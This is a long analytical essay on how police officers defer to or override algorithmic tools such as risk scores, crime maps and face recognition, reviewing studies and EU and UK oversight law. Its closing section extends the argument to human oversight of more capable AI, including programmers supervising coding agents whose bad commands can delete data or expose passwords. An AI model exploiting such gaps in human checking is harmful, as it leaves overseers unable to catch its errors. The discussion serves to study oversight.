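Officers can move part of the way towards a score rather than accept or reject it outright. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,019 Americans, about 29% of whom had worked in law enforcement. Participants estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another serious crime. They then saw another estimate, supposedly from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could revise their own. Someone who moved from 40% to 50% after seeing advice of 80% had given the advice a weight of one quarter.

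About 79% of participants gave the advice less than half weight, whether it came from an algorithm or a judge. They gave the same advice about 6% more weight when it came from the algorithm. Participants' comments about algorithms were a poor guide to their behavior. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every prediction to match the algorithm's.

In a second experiment, about warrants based on face recognition, participants relied more on the algorithm's advice than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. The St. Louis detectives may therefore not be unusual in trusting a match more than a witness. Whether that is a mistake depends on how reliable the match and the witness are.

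Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, found that no kind of explanation made police officers or the public better at telling an AI assistant's good advice from bad. Explanations should help if officers reject good advice because they don't understand it. The study tested 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read invented police notes, chose an area to patrol, saw the assistant's choice and then made a final decision. Some got no explanation, and others got text, graphics or both. The officers who got both reported more trust, but there were only about three officers in each group.

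On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds, and members of the public did so in three. The assistant was right in four rounds and the notes in five, so the officers did no better than if they had copied the assistant. However, the researchers had chosen the correct answers in advance without basing them on real crime, so even a careful reader might not have been able to spot the assistant's mistakes.

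Explanations could still help if they gave officers something to check. A list of the arrests behind a score would let an officer notice that prosecutors had never charged the person, whereas "robbers often flee by the motorway" only repeats what officers already know. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the goal as neither stubbornly rejecting advice nor complacently accepting it. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive won't achieve that.

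### Who gets the blame

None of these participants risked their career, but a real officer can expect more blame for wrongly dismissing a warning than for wrongly following one.

Suppose software flags a man as likely to be keeping illegal guns, and the officer deciding whether to order a raid thinks the flag has an 80% chance of being wrong. Raiding an innocent family does 50 units of harm, and leaving the guns in place does 100. The consequences for the officer are much smaller. If he orders a pointless raid, he faces some criticism (2 units). If he overrides the flag, he has to write a justification (1 unit), and if there were guns after all, he also takes the blame (another 30).

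| | Flag is wrong (80%) | Flag is right (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, if he follows the flag | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Public, if he overrides it | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Officer, if he follows the flag | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Officer, if he overrides it | 1 | 31 | 7 |

Overriding is twice as good for the public as following the flag, but more than four times as bad for the officer. The public is better off if he overrides whenever he is more than two-thirds sure that the flag is wrong, but he is better off overriding only when he is about 97% sure. Abolishing the written justification would lower his threshold only to about 94%, because most of the burden of overriding comes from the blame. For his threshold to match the public's, a pointless raid would have to harm him by 16.5 units instead of 2.

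The numbers are invented. In other cases, the officer's caution is good for everyone. For example, an unnecessary visit to a woman whom VioGén has wrongly scored as high-risk does little harm, so the officer should probably make it even if he doubts the score. Blame distorts decisions most when a wrong flag mainly hurts someone else, such as a driver on a Texas highway.

The risk of blame also helps explain why officers who dismiss a crime map may still accept a score about a named person. Ignoring a square on the map usually leaves no record, but a dismissed score can come up at an inquiry, as the English chief inspector feared. In Xinjiang, fear and arrest quotas put far heavier pressure on officials. Organisations also differ in how free officers are to disagree with the software. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar crime-prediction systems in which Dutch officers treated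 the software as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from its recommendations.

Officers may also feel less responsible when a machine seems to have made the decision, whether or not anyone would blame them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this a "moral buffer", a term from earlier research on automation. Unlike fear of blame, which makes officers worry about a decision, a moral buffer may lead them to hardly think about it. Akue (2026), in *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, notes that nobody had measured this reduced sense of responsibility. Her master's project at Brunel University set out to measure it by showing police and intelligence staff an ambiguous terrorism case, with or without an AI risk score.

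### The effort of refusing

In many systems, an officer can accept a flag with one click but must write an explanation to reject it. If he gets 30 flags in a shift, doubts ten of them and needs 15 minutes to justify each rejection, rejecting all ten would take two and a half hours. He will probably reject only the flags he feels strongly about, and the log will overstate how often he agrees with the system.

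Checking a flag takes effort too, even before any paperwork. In the study by Mehrotra and colleagues, 12 members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went with the AI because checking whether it was right was too much work. This looks like automation bias, though they didn't necessarily think the AI was reliable. Making the AI's answers easier to check might help them more than a warning about trusting computers.

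A heavy workload doesn't always lead officers to accept more flags. Busy officers tend to do whatever takes less time, which usually means accepting a risk score and, when the system flags a square on a map, not going there. A force that wants to know what its officers think of a system should therefore make agreeing and disagreeing take about the same effort, for example by asking for a one-sentence reason either way.

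### Why judges may behave differently

Judges often depart from risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence in the research that judges rely on them too much, and only limited evidence on when departures improve decisions. The best clues come from the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which a small minority of judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct on bail. Both groups considered details beyond the score, but only the better judges seem to have chosen relevant ones. The study covered just 62 judges, so this explanation is tentative.

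Judges can also give too much weight to the current charge. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. But an analysis of the first field trial found that following the algorithm's recommendations alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

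Some departures from algorithmic advice look like selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite research from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black defendant. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool, Black people tended to get longer sentences. Departures linked to a person's age, marital status or job made sentences more lenient. Fear of blame alone doesn't easily explain that leniency, because the public is more likely to blame a judge for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have.

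Judges who are given a score have two advantages over an officer who receives a flag. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer usually argue opposite sides in front of a judge, so somebody has a reason to point out that the score is wrong. An officer at the roadside or in a control room rarely hears anyone argue against the flag. Judges also have much clearer authority to decide than a patrol officer acting on a sergeant's instructions.

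The gap between judges who follow a score 70% of the time and Spanish officers who accept 95% of VioGén's scores may be smaller than it looks, because the officers can also disagree through their answers on the form. Kennedy and colleagues found no detectable difference in how much weight police and lawyers gave an algorithm's advice, though they had too few judges to compare. If police and lawyers respond similarly to the same advice, working conditions probably matter more than profession.

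## Does deference grow with time and use?

Few researchers have followed the same police officers for several years to see whether they stop checking a system's flags, as many people expect. Most claims that deference grows rest on a measurement from a single point in time. The claim about automation bias in Durham, for example, concerns how often officers followed a tool, not whether they followed it more than they used to. Spain's 95% figure also seems to be a single, old measurement. The Politieacademie, the Dutch police academy, studied how four pilot teams introduced crime prediction.

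Comparing new officers with experienced ones doesn't show whether deference grows with use either. One of VioGén's designers says that officers experienced with the system tend to trust it. They may have come to trust it more over time, but the sceptics may have moved to other jobs, or the software may have improved and deserved more trust. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure the same officers' deference at least twice and know how often the system was wrong each time. The official in Xinjiang whose colleagues went from reporting villagers to clearing them automatically did describe a change over time, but relied on memory.

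### Thirty-one months with Dutch intelligence officers

The best long study comes from the Netherlands, where police built their own crime map, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divided the country into 125-by-125-metre squares and used 47 variables, such as recent burglaries and average house prices, to estimate the chance of a burglary or another common crime in each square. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes how one police station used CAS between October 2016 and April 2019. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing an intelligence department of about 15 people, did some of their work herself, sat in on 47 management meetings and conducted 33 interviews. She later published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

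The intelligence officers had to turn the map into advice for the local managers who decided where to send patrols. Before CAS, they had mostly searched databases for other officers, a job that required no knowledge of police work. Now they were supposed to add background to the predictions and explain what caused them.

At first they passed on every prediction, clicking through 168 time slots each week and typing the results into a Word document. One of them told a management meeting that she was struggling to interpret the predictions and had decided to take CAS "at face value". Her deference came more from uncertainty than from faith in the software. Some of her colleagues assumed that the managers would know what was behind the predictions, but the managers didn't, and they found the lists too long to use.

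The intelligence officers then tried to find out why a square turned red. The data scientists who had built CAS gave them a list of its variables, but said the algorithm could not easily show the reason for a particular prediction. So the intelligence officers checked the burglary reports and identified a likely flaw. If a family had been out from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., CAS seemed to count the burglary at 8 a.m., which would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. The data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an intelligence officer complained that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist answered that the place was a parking area.

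The intelligence officers had the time and independent information to question CAS but no authority to change it, so they could only change what they passed on. They cut the predictions from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two, and deleted any that made no sense to them, such as burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before.

Eventually they more or less stopped using CAS and based their advice on an Excel-based tool built for sorting past police reports. One of them said they would identify a problem themselves, then look at CAS and say, "oh, well, it supports our judgment". This is close to selective adherence, since they treated predictions they agreed with as support and apparently changed little in response to the others.

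The managers never noticed how much the intelligence officers changed CAS's output. The head of the intelligence department told his staff not to bother managers with which tools they had used, and the long document was cut to a single slide of recommendations that gave no source. Managers looked at their phones during the presentations and afterwards mostly did what the slide recommended. One assumed that people who knew about CAS had thought the recommendations through. When burglaries fell by 47% in a year and the station won a national award, managers largely credited the algorithm, although by then the intelligence officers were discarding most of its predictions and adding information of their own. Waardenburg points out that burglars may instead have moved into cybercrime.

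Managers at this station deferred increasingly to the intelligence officers, whose advice they thought came from the algorithm, while the influence of CAS itself shrank. An auditor who interviewed only the managers would have concluded that the station relied on the software more every year.

The advice also began to name people. CAS's designers had left out data on individuals to prevent profiling, but managers said the predictions would make more sense if the intelligence officers "dared to add suspects". The officers then added the names of people who had previously been active in the area. A manager could therefore receive a prediction about a place as a flag on a named person, which appeared to have the software's backing even though the software used no data on individuals.

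Waardenburg did not count how often the intelligence officers' advice matched CAS, and nobody tested whether they predicted crime better than the software. CAS was already in use when she arrived, so she relied partly on two long-serving officers to reconstruct the early changes. But she also attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers, and by the end of her fieldwork the officers there agreed that they needed to replace the predictions. This makes it less likely that her station was unusual.

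### Systems that police dropped

CAS officially remained in use for years after this department had set it aside. *Predictive policing*, a paper on two Dutch systems, dates the nationwide use of CAS to 2019, the year Waardenburg's fieldwork ended. The official Algorithm Register entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, lists the system as in use from October 2015 to December 2025 and says that staff combined its results with other police information.

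In his answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the justice minister wrote that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. He said it no longer met the police's standards and that fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He gave no figure for how many teams were still looking at it.

The minister also said that the police had changed CAS several times. For instance, it used neighbourhood statistics such as income until 2022. A department that gave up on CAS in 2018 would probably not have noticed if a later version had been better. Officers stop learning about a system when they routinely ignore it, just as they do when they routinely accept its output.

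Other withdrawals provide even less evidence about use. When Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, the police chief cited its cost during the pandemic, while campaigners credited their protests, according to The Next Web. Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* says Dutch police had used RTI-G, a score that predicted whether a person would become violent, since 2015. They withdrew it in 2023 after critical press reports, citing doubts about its usefulness, according to NL Times (2023). PrivacyWeb reports that Marc Schuilenburg, a professor who read the documents behind the score, told journalists its risk factors were ten years old and "were never looked at again". If the police didn't re-examine the score, they probably didn't track how officers' use of it changed.

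Trials in Shreveport and London come closest to repeated measurements of deference, and neither shows it growing. In Shreveport, map-based patrols dwindled, mainly because money and staff ran short. In London's face-recognition trials, operators became more willing to reject alerts after a run of mistaken stops. They learned within minutes that they had stopped the wrong people, but few police systems give such quick feedback.

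### How deference could grow

Deference can grow after a long run of flags without a problem. In laboratory studies of aviation, people who monitor a very reliable automated system tend to miss its rare failures. In policing, an operator has a reason to relax if every face match turns out to be correct. But if a patrol goes to a square marked on a crime map and nothing happens, the prediction looks wrong, and officers in Philadelphia complained after three quiet nights. Long experience may therefore make officers more accepting of face-recognition alerts and less interested in crime maps.

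Apparent successes can also mislead. VeriPol, a Spanish program, used the wording of crime reports to guess which ones were false. In a June 2017 pilot in Malaga and Murcia, the person who made the report confessed to lying in 83.54% of the cases the program identified as false, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports*. An officer who sees this repeatedly will probably come to trust the program. But he may have questioned those people harder because it had flagged them, and he would rarely hear about the false reports it missed.

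Officers could also lose the skill to check predictions. Most evidence for this comes from aviation and medicine, where researchers can switch the machine off and see how well pilots fly or doctors read scans without it. Nobody seems to have run this test on police. The Dutch intelligence officers instead learned a great deal about burglary, because CAS gave no reasons for its predictions and they had to look for them. They might have learned less if the software had supplied a plausible reason with every square.

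Staff who have only worked with the system may never learn to do the job without it. The Pennsylvania hotline workers who caught some of their software's mistakes had learned the job without a score, and their successors may not have. Nobody has compared the two groups, so this is a guess. Newcomers to the Dutch department learned to use CAS, some from Waardenburg herself, but they also sat beside colleagues who distrusted it.

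Some evidence from policing suggests that people become more dependent when they lose other sources of information. The Dutch intelligence officers could replace CAS because they had direct access to the police databases. Their managers at first received a long document, which they could have challenged, but eventually received only one slide. However, the managers had asked for less information, so impatience may explain their deference equally well.

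The best evidence from policing concerns targets built around a system's output. A Dutch patrol officer told Waardenburg that a prediction used to be a notice of a higher burglary risk, and one could only hope that crews would drive past. Later, managers wanted crews to report at the end of the shift that they had been there and had seen nothing. Such reporting, like ResourceRouter's tracking of patrols, will probably increase visits whether or not officers believe the map, so acceptance rates may rise only because managers have started counting visits.

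### When checking stops paying

Even a careful officer who has no targets to meet and has lost no skill could have good reason to stop checking. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an operator starts with no idea how often a system is wrong and treats every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. He checks n flags and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each clean flag makes the higher error rates less plausible. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted by how plausible they now are, gives:

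expected error rate = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that one missed error is as bad as doing 50 checks, and that a check always catches an error. The expected harm from skipping the next check is then equivalent to doing 50/(n + 2) checks.

| Flags checked without an error | Expected error rate | Expected cost of skipping the next check (in checks) |
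|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 8 | 10% | 5 |
| 18 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 48 | 2% | 1 |
| 98 | 1% | 0.5 |

After 48 clean flags, the burden of a check equals the harm it can be expected to prevent, and after one more it is slightly greater. The operator then stops checking, which is reasonable given what he has seen. But his estimate of the error rate now stays at about 2% whatever happens to the system. If a software change raises the rate to 10%, the flags will look the same to him, and he will miss about 50 errors in the next 500. The harm from those errors will equal the burden of 2,500 checks.

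He could also stop checking because of luck. If the true error rate is 5%, checking is still worthwhile, but about 85 in every 1,000 operators would see 48 flags in a row without an error by chance.

Dutch probation staff used OxRec, which estimates the risk of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. In February 2026 an inspectorate found that OxRec had been applying the formula for prisoners to suspects and the other way round, as NL Times (2026) reports. The OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) says the errors had affected decisions since 2018. Probation organisations could decide not to follow OxRec's advice, but staff may have checked many scores carefully without noticing the swapped formulas, because one person's score doesn't look obviously wrong and reoffending may only come to light much later.

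The figure of 48 depends on several assumptions. The operator believes the error rate never changes. If he thought it might, his older clean flags would be weaker evidence and he would have a reason to keep checking. He also considers only the next flag. If he planned ahead, he would check somewhat longer, because finding an error would change how he treated later flags. Someone who trusted the system from the start would stop sooner. And if a missed error were only ten times as bad for him personally as having to do a check, however much it hurt the public, he would stop after eight flags.

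If the officer knows that his checks catch only half of all errors, he still stops checking after about 48 clean flags, but the expected error rate at that point is about 4% instead of 2%. The stopping point barely changes because a clean record is less reassuring but each check is also less likely to catch an error, and these two effects almost cancel out.

The example also assumes that he learns of errors only through his own checks. That isn't true of a face-recognition operator in London, whose colleagues on the street will usually discover a wrong match when they ask for identification. It is closer to true of a federal agent who flags a car and is never told that the search found nothing.

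An operator who wanted to keep learning could continue checking one flag in ten, chosen at random. If the error rate rose to 10%, he would on average miss nine errors before finding the first one, after 100 flags.

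## Do rules requiring a human decision work?

An operator who has checked 49 flags without finding an error can have good reason to skip the next one. Legislators mostly address this risk by requiring a person to make the final decision, or at least to be able to overrule the software. Such a rule can ensure that an officer sees every flag, but it can't easily make the officer look for errors he doesn't expect to find.

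### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including tools that help police assess whether someone will offend. *Article 14*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system.

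This gives the operator the authority to refuse and some of the information needed to use it. The article doesn't mention enough time to check each flag, or protection from blame for a wrong override, and it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors operators catch. It also leaves out crime maps, the most common kind of predictive policing. The law lecturer Gikay (2026) points out in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that the Act neither bans these maps nor treats them as high-risk, unless they profile individuals.

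Article 14 adds a second check for systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. How much this helps depends on what happens when these people disagree. Suppose each person independently confirms half of all false matches and nine in ten correct ones.

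| Rule | False matches accepted | Correct matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 50% | 90% |
| Both must confirm | 25% | 81% |
| Either is enough | 75% | 99% |

These numbers are invented, but the EU rule corresponds to the second row. London's trials were closer to the third, because officers went ahead with a stop when operators disagreed. If the second operator copies the first, the result is the same as with one operator. Under a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two can be the person running the system, and automatic log entries are enough to record their checks. The log would therefore look the same whether they compared carefully or just clicked quickly. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police and border agencies from the second check if they consider it disproportionate.

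The Act bans police from using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. An officer's signature on a score therefore doesn't meet this exception unless those facts came before the score.

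The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a banned system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban probably also covers a tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. A system that also uses other information can fall outside the ban, but only if that information is "real, substantial and meaningful". VioGén would probably fall outside it, since police use it after a woman has reported a particular man. A points list like the one in Los Angeles is harder to classify because it counts handgun arrests, which are verifiable facts, but also stops that find nothing, which aren't linked to any crime.

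*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Act doesn't apply to AI used only for national security, and that the guidelines don't explain where national security ends and policing begins. Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but nobody had announced any enforcement when the think tank reviewed it in early 2026.

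A separate EU directive on police data restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In 2022, the EU's highest court set a stricter standard for airline passenger data. When software matches a passenger to possible terrorism or serious crime, a person must review the match individually, without automation and using objective criteria. The European Commission thinks this ruling may also help define "human assessment" under the ban.

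Police don't yet have to follow much of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Police have until August 2030 to comply for systems they already use when the duties start, unless a system's design changes significantly. The regulation also softened a duty already in force, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

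| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | In force since February 2025 |
| EU limits on solely automated police decisions | In force through national laws |
| EU human oversight of high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027; August 2030 for many older public systems |
| EU two-person check on remote biometric matches | Same dates |
| UK safeguards for police decisions without meaningful human involvement | Fully in force since February 2026 |

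### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

British law doesn't generally require a human decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a police decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision seriously harms someone, the force must tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data also need the person's explicit consent or a basis in law.

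A force can skip these safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid hindering the detection of crime, as long as it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, describes the reasons for this exemption as "limited", although preventing and detecting crime is most of what police do. A later review also comes too late to prevent harm to someone officers have already stopped and searched. The ICO, the data regulator, tells forces in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* that they may now make significant automated decisions "in more circumstances".

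The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires forces to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't count. The intelligence services face a much easier test. Their decisions aren't "entirely automated" if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if that person never looked at the score. A police officer who approved a score without looking at it should fail the stricter test, but the force's records might not show that he hadn't looked. The force also has an incentive to count his approval as meaningful, because it then doesn't have to tell the person affected about an automated decision.

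### Green's case against these rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that rules like these give false reassurance. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals Green reviewed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people to catch a system's mistakes, which most research suggests people can't do reliably. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Governments often adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check them, a task Green considers harder than making the prediction.

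Green also argues that these rules legitimise bad systems. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, because they could still depart from it. It upheld the defendant's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But judges have no reason to use a score if they may use it only when it changes nothing.

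The rules can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief said face recognition hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". He had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives, because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use.

There is good evidence that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, but they can sometimes catch errors. Green acknowledges that staff at the Pennsylvania hotline overrode many of their software's mistakes. Some of the evidence about judges is also weaker than it looks. Green treats judges' overrides of release recommendations as harmful because they increase detention. Detention harms defendants, but nobody knows how those detained would have behaved if released.

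Checking a prediction is sometimes no harder than making one. For example, an officer can quickly settle whether a face match is right by looking at the person's passport. Green's argument is therefore strongest against rules that require officers to reconsider a score without any new information.

It is harder to prove that the rules keep bad systems in use. Officials do cite human oversight to defend their systems. The Pennsylvania agency said its tool had few, if any, unintended harms because workers used their own discretion. But this doesn't show that the agency would have dropped the tool without that argument. Human decision-making doesn't always protect the institution, either, since the jury in Alek Schott's case found the county liable for the stop.

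Green adds that some systems are unjust however accurate they are, that even perfect human oversight would help to legitimise them, and that police face recognition should be banned. That conclusion depends on a moral view of surveillance, which someone could reject while accepting the evidence about human error.

### Requiring institutions to justify a system first

Green would instead require agencies to justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that any promised human oversight works. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. Developers would test the system with members of the public, then with practitioners in a lab. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts,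 must approve surveillance technology. Once the system was in use, the agency would have to monitor how staff used it.

The failure of OxRec in the Netherlands supports this approach. Probation staff could hardly have spotted the swapped formulas by checking individual scores, but an investigation of the whole system found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

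But legislators could keep human-oversight rules and add Green's tests to them. Article 14 already requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". If regulators tested this with experiments like those Langer and colleagues describe, rather than with checklists, police would have to produce much of the evidence Green wants.

Some of this evidence may not exist until police use the system. Researchers can test officers on face matches in a lab because they know who is in the photographs, but they can't easily test whether officers spot a badly chosen square on a crime map, or recreate the fear of being blamed for a murder. Approval can also go out of date. The Dutch intelligence officers largely gave up on CAS within about three years, so a council that approved the original procedure would soon have been supervising a different one.

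Gikay argues that bans and moratoria prevent police from gathering the evidence needed for good regulation. A strict demand for proof in advance could have the same effect. London's experience partly supports this, because the force learned from years of use and false alerts became rare. But using a system doesn't automatically produce evidence about oversight. Spain's 95% figure, for example, is old. In London, the most useful figures came from trials in which an outside researcher sat with the operators. A small trial with independent observers and published results could provide the evidence Green asks for without a long ban.

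### Which safeguards have police tried?

Legislators could also require specific checks rather than human oversight in general. The main studies of police systems contain few real tests of them.

| Safeguard | Closest police example | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for agreeing and disagreeing | None; Spanish officers give reasons only when they disagree | Nothing |
| Independent second review | Street officers in a London trial received the same alerts as the van | They rejected none of the matches that the van had accepted |
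| Logged overrides | Spanish officers record whether they agree with VioGén | About 95% agreement, but not whether the changes were right |
| Random audits of accepted flags | None; an outside researcher followed every alert in six London trials | 14 of the 22 people stopped were the wrong person |
| Planted errors | None; a fault at the Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline had a similar effect | Staff declined to investigate 43% of the cases marked by mistake |
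| Power to suspend | Dutch police withdrew RTI-G and CAS | When and why they withdrew them, but not the effect on decisions |

Requiring officers to give reasons for every decision, whether they agree with the system or not, would remove the extra paperwork for disagreeing, but not the extra blame. Some American agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. A force could require reasons for every decision at half of its stations, chosen at random, and compare how many known errors officers in each group catch in training exercises.

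More evidence supports asking officers to record their own view before they see the software's advice. Experiments that Green cites found that this can improve decisions, but it may not be enough by itself. The retired Dutch officers in the patrol experiment recorded their view first and still chose no better than the AI assistant.

The London street officers weren't independent reviewers, because they could act before anyone had finished checking. A blind review would make them wait for both answers before acting, and that delay matters more in a crowd than in a detective's office. Detectives in many departments ignored "lead only" policies, so a second review probably needs a system that blocks the next step until someone has completed that review.

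Logging overrides takes little effort, and Green recommends using the logs to look for racial disparities. If officers raise the scores of Black suspects more often than those of white suspects with the same score, an auditor has a good reason to read the files, even without knowing which scores were wrong. Some data-protection authorities go further in their guidance and treat very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. This could push officers to override the system just to look independent. Nearly all of London's current face-recognition alerts seem to be correct, so an operator who rejected one in ten for that reason would mostly be letting wanted people go. Green objects that if a system needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

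Police have often dropped systems, but usually after outside criticism or official reviews rather than because operators reported too many errors. Article 14's stop button would let an operator halt a system, but a patrol officer could not realistically withdraw software nationwide.

A force could instead decide in advance which audit result would trigger a suspension. Suppose it checks 100 randomly chosen accepted flags a month and suspends the system if six or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, the force would suspend the system by chance about once every five years. If a software change raised the rate to 10%, the first audit afterwards would trigger a suspension about 94% of the time, even if every operator had stopped checking. This could work for face matches but would hardly work for crime maps, because auditors can rarely tell which of their flags were wrong.

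### British proposals in 2026

The Home Office has consulted on a new legal framework for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. According to Gikay, common proposals include a ban or moratorium on face recognition in public places and a ban on predictive policing. In a January 2026 response, Gikay opposes bans and recommends that Parliament set general rules and leave the details to regulations and codes of practice, which are easier to change.

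Police currently authorise their own face-recognition deployments. Gikay would let them continue to do so for most deployments, but require independent authorisation for specified ones that need closer scrutiny. Searches of databases that don't belong to law enforcement would also need authorisation, with stricter requirements for riskier searches. This would move some responsibility from the operator to the institution, as Green wants. But someone who authorises a deployment beforehand can check only its purpose and watchlist, because officers won't yet have accepted any alerts.

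Gikay would leave number-plate cameras out of the new law, because they don't use biometric data and British police already follow detailed rules on them. The American traffic stops are a reason for caution about this exemption, since software can make someone a suspect from their route alone. The new law would cover predictive tools, including crime maps, which the EU's high-risk rules mostly don't cover.

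Gikay also proposes an independent body to set and enforce standards and handle complaints. Such a body could require forces to report how many false matches their operators caught and how many correct ones they rejected. To get those figures, forces would have to find out whether the rejected alerts were correct, perhaps by having a second reviewer compare the saved images.

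## What does this suggest about overseeing more capable AI?

The EU's rule that a person must be able to overrule a high-risk system also applies outside policing, including to AI far more capable than a crime map. The police evidence may be a warning about how well such oversight will work. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Officers often fail to catch the errors of police software.
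2. They fail mainly because of their working conditions. One person gets many outputs, checking takes effort, errors rarely come to light, and holding things up brings more blame than going along.
3. People who oversee more capable AI work under similar conditions.
4. No better way of checking makes up for this.

If all four are true, people will often miss the errors of more capable AI too.

### How much of the police evidence carries over

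Officers often miss errors, at least in the few places where anyone has counted. In London's face-recognition trials, the checks before a stop caught, at best, just over half of the wrong alerts. Nobody knows how often officers miss errors in crime maps and most risk scores.

It is less certain that working conditions explain why officers miss errors. No police study has changed officers' workload, or the blame they face, and then counted the errors they let through. Sometimes an order from above explains more, as it did in Xinjiang. Laperruque gives a possible American example. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials treat a match from their face-recognition app as "definitive", and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. If Thompson is right, an officer who accepts a wrong match is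 following policy, so such cases are weak evidence about overseers who are free to reject a system's output.

Many police tools were also crude. HunchLab had to pick three squares even in the quietest district, so officers often lost little by ignoring them. People would have less reason to ignore a better system, so they probably won't disregard more capable AI as widely as officers disregarded crime maps.

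One of the officers' advantages may not carry over to more capable AI either. The best police checks relied on something the software lacked, such as the Swiss officer's sense that a burglary came out of a troubled relationship. If an AI system has processed every relevant file and has more expertise in the subject than its overseers, they have less to add, though they still know best what they want it to do.

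### Programmers who supervise AI agents

Programmers who use coding agents provide a more direct test of whether the working conditions are similar. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer. A bad command can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Their answers suggest that at least three of the four conditions exist here too.

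| Condition | Example from policing | Developers in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Many outputs per person | 2,632 face alerts around one football final | 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code |
| Checking takes effort | Reading a case file before accepting a score | 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written |
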